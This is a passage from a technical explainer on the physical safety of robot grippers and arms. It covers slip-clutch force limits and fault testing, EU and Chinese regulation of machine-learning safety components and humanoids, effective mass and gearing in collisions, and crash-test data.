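6. Repeat these tests at the places where a hand could meet the highest force, such as close to a finger's hinge, and with the thickest body part that fits.

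Rapid reversals matter because a finger on a spring can resonate. A 200-gram finger on a spring of 3.5 N per millimeter naturally vibrates at about 21 Hz. An interface that accepts 50 commands per second can drive the motor back and forth up to 25 times a second, which is fast enough to excite this vibration if the motor can keep up. The finger could then hit a hand faster than it would in a single closing movement, and a test at only one reversal rate could miss this.

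A test script can't try every possible sequence of commands, but a slip clutch sets the sustained force regardless of the sequence. The sequence mainly affects how fast the finger is moving when it makes contact, so the tester can concentrate on finding the highest contact speed. An automatic search that keeps changing the commands to increase the measured force is also useful.

The tester then repeats the procedure with a cold motor and worn parts, including flattened or hardened pads and a clutch with the highest friction the manufacturer expects.

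The last round introduces one fault at a time. The table shows the expected sustained force, in newtons, for a gripper whose clutch normally slips at 80 N. It compares a motor that can push with 200 N and one that can push with 130 N.

| Condition | 200 N motor | 130 N motor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy keeps commanding full closure | 80 | 80 |
| Force sensor stuck at zero | 80 | 80 |
| Friction in the clutch up by half | 120 | 120 |
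| Clutch jammed | 200 | 130 |

If the clutch jams, nothing keeps the stronger motor's force below 140 N. The weaker motor provides a second limit that does not depend on the clutch. The gripper passes if every reading, including those taken with a fault, stays within the permitted force and pressure. New pads, springs, motors or motor settings require a new force test, but a new policy does not as long as the interface accepts the same commands.

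### Separate safety controllers and the rules for them

Some manufacturers are adding a safety controller that runs separately from the policy. According to Robotics & Automation News, Generative Bionics combines AI with "independent safety-critical control systems" and a skin that covers its Gene.01 humanoid. The skin detects force, pressure, contact, proximity and temperature. New Atlas' *Generative Bionics' smart robot skin prevents collisions* reports that the company has partnered with the German firm Synapticon to produce actuators and carry out safety testing in Europe. The company plans its first shipyard tests for early 2027 and a commercial launch between 2028 and 2030, so the design has yet to be proven at work.

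An independent controller keeps a faulty policy from disabling the safety function, but the controller needs a safe action to take. On a fixed industrial arm, it can usually cut the torque. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety*, a page promoting the firm's own work, explains that this does not work for a two-legged humanoid, which can fall over without torque. The firm adds that there is no standard safety architecture for humanoids yet. A passive limit in the gripper avoids part of this problem because it limits grip force while the legs stay powered.

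The EU's Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess six categories of machinery, according to a European Parliament summary. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and another is machinery with such systems built in. A network that limits the gripper's force could therefore need an outside assessment, while a clutch that does the same job would fall into neither category because it doesn't use machine learning.

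It is less clear whether a network counts as self-evolving if its weights no longer change. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it does, because the behavior still results from learning, but this is one organization's interpretation and not a ruling. The regulation, as quoted by the consultancy IBF Solutions, requires manufacturers to assess hazards that are foreseeable as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behavior. That wording fits a robot with a frozen network less well than one that keeps learning.

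In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed how these rules relate to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Until the new requirements have standards under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

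The same law revised the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A policy that only automates a task would seem not to meet the first condition, but it could meet the second if a bad command can crush someone's hand. A passive force limit weakens that argument for the gripper, though the policy might still endanger people in other ways, for example by swinging the arm into them. It is uncertain how authorities will apply the definition to such a robot.

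The rules for humanoids are at an earlier stage. ISO is still preparing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must balance actively, but China's first six national humanoid standards take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They recommend a top walking speed of 0.5 meters per second near people and a success rate of at least 90% when one arm grasps rigid objects.

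Neither figure limits how hard a robot can squeeze. Even in an impact, 0.5 meters per second was enough for the 4 kg robot in the earlier illustration to hit a trapped hand with 274 N. Mandatory Chinese rules may address such contacts more directly. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that the government opened a consultation from 3 to 9 December on plans for several compulsory humanoid standards, including one on mechanical safety. A proposed standard on ethical design would also require the user to confirm any intimate physical contact before it begins.

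## Where the comparison with the hand fails for rigid industrial robots

A finger can bump into someone without hurting them, partly because little mass moves with it. An industrial arm has hundreds of times as much mass behind its gripper, and its gears keep it from yielding when someone pushes back. Soft fingers and a clutch can make the squeeze between the jaws safe, but they do not limit the force of the arm.

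### The mass behind the contact

In the tapping experiment, Jindrich and colleagues put the finger's kinetic energy at 2.7 millijoules when it hit the sensor at 0.75 meters per second. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so the effective mass at the fingertip is

m = 2 × 0.0027/0.75² ≈ 0.010 kg

or about 10 grams. This is a rough figure because they calculated the energy from an estimate of the finger's inertia. It lies between the 6 grams and the roughly 20 grams in Hajian and Howe's two reports.

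The peak force on a fixed body part grows with the square root of the effective mass, according to the impact formula. The 4 kg robot from the earlier illustration has 400 times the fingertip's mass, so it produces 20 times the peak force at the same speed and stiffness. At 0.5 meters per second, the robot would exert 274 N on a trapped hand, and the finger about 14 N. If the hand can move away, the robot's peak force is about 7 times the finger's.

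The finger acts like a 10-gram object only while its joints are loose enough for the arm behind it to keep moving. *AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an effective mass of 2.76 kg for the end of a human arm. If a person stiffened their wrist and fingers enough to strike a fixed body part with all of that mass, the 4 kg robot would hit only 1.2 times as hard.

### How gears add mass

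Part of a robot's effective mass is the reflected inertia of its motors. It grows with the square of the gear ratio N because the rotor (the spinning part of the motor) turns N times as fast as the joint, and kinetic energy depends on the square of speed. At a distance r from the joint, a rotor with inertia J acts like a mass of

m = N²J/r²

Suppose a finger is 0.1 m long and its motor has a rotor inertia of 0.000001 kg·m² and a gear ratio of 100. The reflected inertia is 0.01 kg·m², which acts like 1 kg at the fingertip. The rotor might weigh only 30 grams, but this effective mass is 100 times that of a human fingertip. The same rotor and gear ratio added an effective 100 kg to the jaw in the earlier example because the pinion there had a radius of only 10 mm.

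Morgan and colleagues calculate that reflected inertia more than doubles the effective mass of arms with gear ratios of 80 or more. Their own robot, AthenaZero, has ratios of only 5 in its shoulders and elbows. They swung a 1 kg pendulum into its wrist and into the wrist of a Franka Research 3, a common research arm with high gear ratios. They measured an effective mass of 0.83 kg and a peak force of 124 N for AthenaZero, compared with 3.3 kg and 208 N for the Franka. At equal impact speeds, the difference in mass should lower the force by only about 23%, but AthenaZero's peak force was 40% lower. A difference in the softness of the two contacts may explain the rest.

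A controller can make an arm respond to contact as if it were lighter, but it acts too late to reduce the force of the initial impact. According to Morgan and colleagues, control typically reduces the apparent motor inertia by a factor of four to six at most.

### Gears that do not yield

High-ratio gears also resist a slow push, because the gearbox multiplies the motor friction felt at the finger by the gear ratio. If the motor needs 0.01 newton-meters to overcome its own friction and drives the 0.1 m finger through a 100:1 gearbox, a person must push on the fingertip with 10 N before the finger moves. Friction between the gear teeth increases this force, and so does a powered servo, which pushes back.

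Some transmissions do not move when the gripper's jaw is pushed. In a gripper with a lead screw, a push on the jaw produces a torque on the screw, and friction in the thread resists it. Both the torque and the friction grow in proportion to the push, so if friction prevents movement at 10 N, it also does so at 1,000 N. This self-locking occurs when the slope of the thread is less than the friction coefficient. A screw 8 mm across that advances 2 mm per turn has a slope of about 0.08, so a friction coefficient of 0.15 locks it. Worm gears with shallow threads lock for the same reason.

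When the power fails, a self-locking gripper keeps hold of a trapped hand because its jaws stay locked and the compressed tissue still presses against them. A spring behind the gripper finger helps maintain the force by pushing the finger further in as the tissue relaxes.

The arm can cause the same problem. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes an emergency stop that cuts power to the drives and engages the brakes simultaneously. If the arm has pinned a hand to a table, the brakes keep the hand pinned. Like the gripper, the arm therefore needs a release that works without power and that a trapped person can reach.

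A gripper without high-ratio gears can be much more compliant. Lee, Choi and Jeong (2026), in *Ultra-Low-Impedance Robotic Gripper for High-Bandwidth and Transparent Physical Interaction*, built a three-fingered gripper whose motors drive the joints directly or through a 1:2 gear stage. With the power off, the finger's stiffness was 50 N per meter in the stiffest direction they measured, so a push of 1 N moves it about 20 mm. This design limits the grasping force to about 18 N and the payload to about 2 kg, less than the gripper's own weight of 2.4 kg.

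### What a soft gripper leaves untouched

An industrial arm whose gripper has soft fingers and a clutch that slips at 80 N can still press a person's hand against a table. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) drove a UR10e and a KUKA iiwa down onto a force gauge more than 400 times each, at 0.20 to 0.40 meters per second. The force varied by more than 100% across the workspace and was highest near the base and low down. For the UR10e at 0.20 meters per second, their fitted equation gives about 400 N at the nearest, lowest point they tested and about 140 N at the farthest, highest one. The standard formula, with half the arm's 30 kg moving mass, gives 212 N everywhere.

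A heavy payload adds its full mass to the robot's effective mass. If the 4 kg robot picks up a 5 kg part, its effective mass rises to 9 kg, and the peak force on a trapped hand at 0.5 meters per second rises from 274 to 411 N. Even if the fingers were soft enough to keep the robot's own mass out of the collision, the 5 kg part alone would produce 306 N.

A sharp tool or workpiece can injure someone at forces that a clutch allows. A force of 80 N on a corner of 1 square millimeter produces about 40 times the pressure limit for the back of the hand. The limits in ISO 10218-2 apply to blunt contact, and there is little data on sharp objects. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran 720 tests on pig feet, which resemble human hands, using a pendulum with an effective mass of 3 to 9 kg and letting the feet recoil. At speeds up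 to 1 meter per second, a pointed metal corner cut the skin in 25 to 32% of impacts and a thin metal sheet in about 6%. At up to 0.5 meters per second, only the corner cut the skin, in about 17% of impacts with the heavier of two simulated human arms.

Glancing blows do less damage than head-on impacts. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,080 further tests, in which glancing blows caused no cuts or abrasions below 0.78 joules for the corner, 1.10 for the sheet and 2.68 for a wedge. Head-on impacts caused injuries at less than half the energy. The 4 kg robot has 0.5 joules of kinetic energy at 0.5 meters per second and 2 joules at 1 meter per second, so even the slower speed may be too fast for a head-on impact with a sharp corner. The corner's threshold for glancing blows could also be lower than 0.78 joules, because some cuts occurred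 at the lowest settings tested. The researchers expect human skin to tolerate no more than pig skin does.

Limiting a robot's force does not always make contact with it safe. At a 2016 safety conference, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots said that an application in which a force-limited robot handles a knife still needs guarding, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016).

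A spring at the gripper gives no protection when another part of the arm hits someone or a hand gets caught between two links. Morgan and colleagues calculated the effective mass at points along whole arms and found that it is about as low at AthenaZero's upper arm as at the outer links of conventional research arms. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) calculates the effective mass for each padded part of a UR10e and uses it to set the threshold for a collision response. This accounts for where the contact occurs, but the protection depends on sensors and software.

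### Crash tests of light and heavy robots

Haddadin and colleagues tested how a robot's mass and joint stiffness affect collisions. They drove the DLR Lightweight Robot III, a 14 kg arm with slightly flexible joints, into a crash-test dummy at up to 2 meters per second. All head, neck and chest injury scores fell within the lowest quarter of the best category used for cars. The arm then hit a volunteer's chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 meters per second, and the volunteer's head at up to 1.5 meters per second, without causing injury.

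When the robot struck a dummy's head, the force lasted only 6 to 10 ms and was nearly over before the torque in the robot's joints began to rise. The slight flexibility of the joints had already isolated the motors from the impact, so making the joints softer in simulations left the contact force practically unchanged. Having the robot react within a millisecond of contact did not help either, because the motors could not remove the energy fast enough. A soft covering reduced the impact.

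Despite these results, Haddadin and colleagues expect that soft joints might still help when a robot hits a softer body part, because the impact lasts longer. They also note that very stiff, heavy industrial robots do not have this separation between motor and impact. But a springy joint can store energy and move its link faster than the motor could, which makes it more dangerous at full speed.

The researchers also tested three KUKA industrial robots, with effective masses of 12, 67 and 1,870 kg, on a simplified dummy head. The two heavier robots had similar scores on the Head Injury Criterion, which car makers calculate from the head's acceleration. A 17 kg robot produces about 90% of the force that an infinitely heavy one would, so extra mass beyond that adds little, as with a free hand. Even the heaviest robot, moving at 3.7 meters per second, had only an estimated 3.6% chance of causing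 a serious head injury. Broken facial bones are a more realistic danger, and a heavy robot could cause them at 0.5 to 1 meter per second.

The lightest KUKA robot scored even lower than the DLR arm because its tool was on a breakaway flange, so only 1.4 kg took part in the impact. This is good evidence that a passive part between a rigid arm and its tool lowers the score, at least in a free collision.

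Clamping the head changes the results substantially. The table gives simulated forces for impacts at 2 meters per second on the upper jaw of a clamped head. Each robot brakes as hard as it can, and the smallest KUKA has no breakaway flange. The last column shows the impact formula's result for a jaw stiffness of about 100 N per millimeter.

| Robot | Weight (kg) | Effective mass (kg) | Simulated force (kN) | Impact formula (kN) |
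| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DLR Lightweight Robot III | 14 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| KUKA KR3 | 54 | 12 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| KUKA KR6 | 235 | 67 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| KUKA KR500 | 2,350 | 1,870 | 23.6 | 27.3 |

The upper jaw breaks at about 0.66 kN, so all four robots could break it. The larger forces show how much worse a heavy robot is, but a real jaw would break long before the force got that high. The formula ignores braking but still gives almost the same results for the three lighter robots, which suggests that braking came too late to help much.

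Even a light, slow arm can be dangerous when it is almost straight. As the elbow straightens, a small joint torque produces a very large force along the arm, much as straightening a bent knee can lift a heavy weight. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that the DLR arm, if it were rigid, could break a clamped upper jaw within the last 27 cm before full extension. Collision detection set to 10% of the maximum joint torque reduced this zone to about 2 cm. Limiting where the arm can move would also help, but both measures normally depend on software.

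Later work supports the distinction between free and clamped impacts. In the 2024 pig-foot tests, injuring feet that could recoil required more than twice the robot mass and speed needed in earlier tests with fixed feet. But Svarny and colleagues' measurements show that a single effective mass cannot describe a robot arm throughout its workspace, so the figures in the table apply only to the positions that Haddadin and colleagues chose.

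Haddadin and colleagues recommended relaxing the limits, but the standards have not done so. The 2006 version of ISO 10218 limited robots to a speed of 0.25 meters per second, a power of 80 watts or a static force of 150 newtons. Haddadin and colleagues considered this far too strict because they were trying to prevent broken bones, whereas the current limits aim to prevent pain and minor injuries. Under these limits, the impact formula with the standard mass estimate gives the UR10e a maximum speed of 0.13 meters per second where it could clamp a hand, about half the old speed limit.

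### Why industrial robots are stiff

Stiffness makes an arm accurate. AthenaZero's low gear ratios leave it with an average position error of about 3 mm when empty and 12 mm with a 1.8 kg load. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that it is less precise than conventional collaborative arms. High gear ratios also let small motors hold heavy loads without overheating, while AthenaZero cannot hold more than 2 kg at full reach for long.

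A soft arm also vibrates after each movement. Suppose a robot carries 10 kg on the flexible wrist from the earlier example, which has a stiffness of 5 N per millimeter and 20 mm of travel. The load alone would compress the wrist by almost 20 mm, leaving almost no travel to cushion a contact. If the wrist had more travel, the load would swing at about 3.6 Hz. With light damping (a tenth of the amount that would prevent swinging), the swing would take about 1.7 seconds to fade to 2% of its initial size. At a stiffness of 100 N per millimeter, the load would sag by 1 mm and settle in about 0.4 seconds. A robot that stops twice in each cycle would spend over 2.5 seconds more per cycle waiting for the load to settle on the softer wrist.

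*Combining Performance and Passivity in Linear Control of Series Elastic Actuators* (Mehta and Losey, 2025) describes an actuator intended to avoid this trade-off by combining a soft spring and a damper with strong motor control. Simulations and experiments suggest that it can move accurately and still protect people in collisions. The spring softens an impact even if the software fails, but the accuracy depends on the controller.

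### Adding compliance to a rigid arm

The simplest compromise is to keep the rigid arm and put the compliance in the wrist or fingers. The stiff arm can then position the gripper accurately, and the soft parts yield without needing sensors. But something still has to detect the contact and stop the arm before the soft parts run out of travel. A breakaway flange also leaves the arm moving until an emergency stop takes effect.

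Moving the robot more slowly reduces the force of an impact but not of a squeeze, and it makes each movement take longer. A 1 m movement takes almost 8 seconds at 0.13 m/s, compared with 1 second at 1 m/s. If the robot slows down only for the last 100 mm, the movement takes about 1.7 seconds, but the controller then has to slow it at the right place.

Limiting the speed with a higher gear ratio does not reduce the energy that the motor's rotor contributes to an impact. Doubling the ratio halves the top speed but quadruples the rotor's reflected inertia, so the rotor's energy at top speed stays the same. This change also doubles the force with which the motor can squeeze.

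Another option is to lock the compliant parts when nobody is near and release them when someone approaches. The robot can then work quickly and accurately most of the time, but its passive protection depends on the sensor that detects people. If the sensor misses someone, the robot is as stiff as any other industrial arm. The lock should need power to stay engaged, so that a power failure leaves the parts soft, but that does not protect a person the sensor has missed.

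Adjusting the speed to the situation has the same weakness. In Zanella and colleagues' example, the average permitted speed near a hand falls from about 2.2 meters per second to about 0.3 if the designer assumes the hand could be trapped and also uses the standard's fixed estimate of the robot's mass. To use the higher speed safely, the robot has to track where people are and whether it could trap them. Most industrial installations do not do this, and their designers assume the worst case instead.

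The remaining option is to keep people away from the robot. A fixed fence does this without sensors or software, though a gate in the fence needs a switch and a reliable way to stop the robot. A laser scanner used instead of a fence must detect each person early enough for the robot to stop before they reach it. If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop, someone walking at 1.6 meters per second covers almost half a meter in that time. The scanner must also allow for its own response time and the distance the robot travels while braking. A fence avoids these delays, but it also prevents people from handing parts to the robot or working on a part with it.
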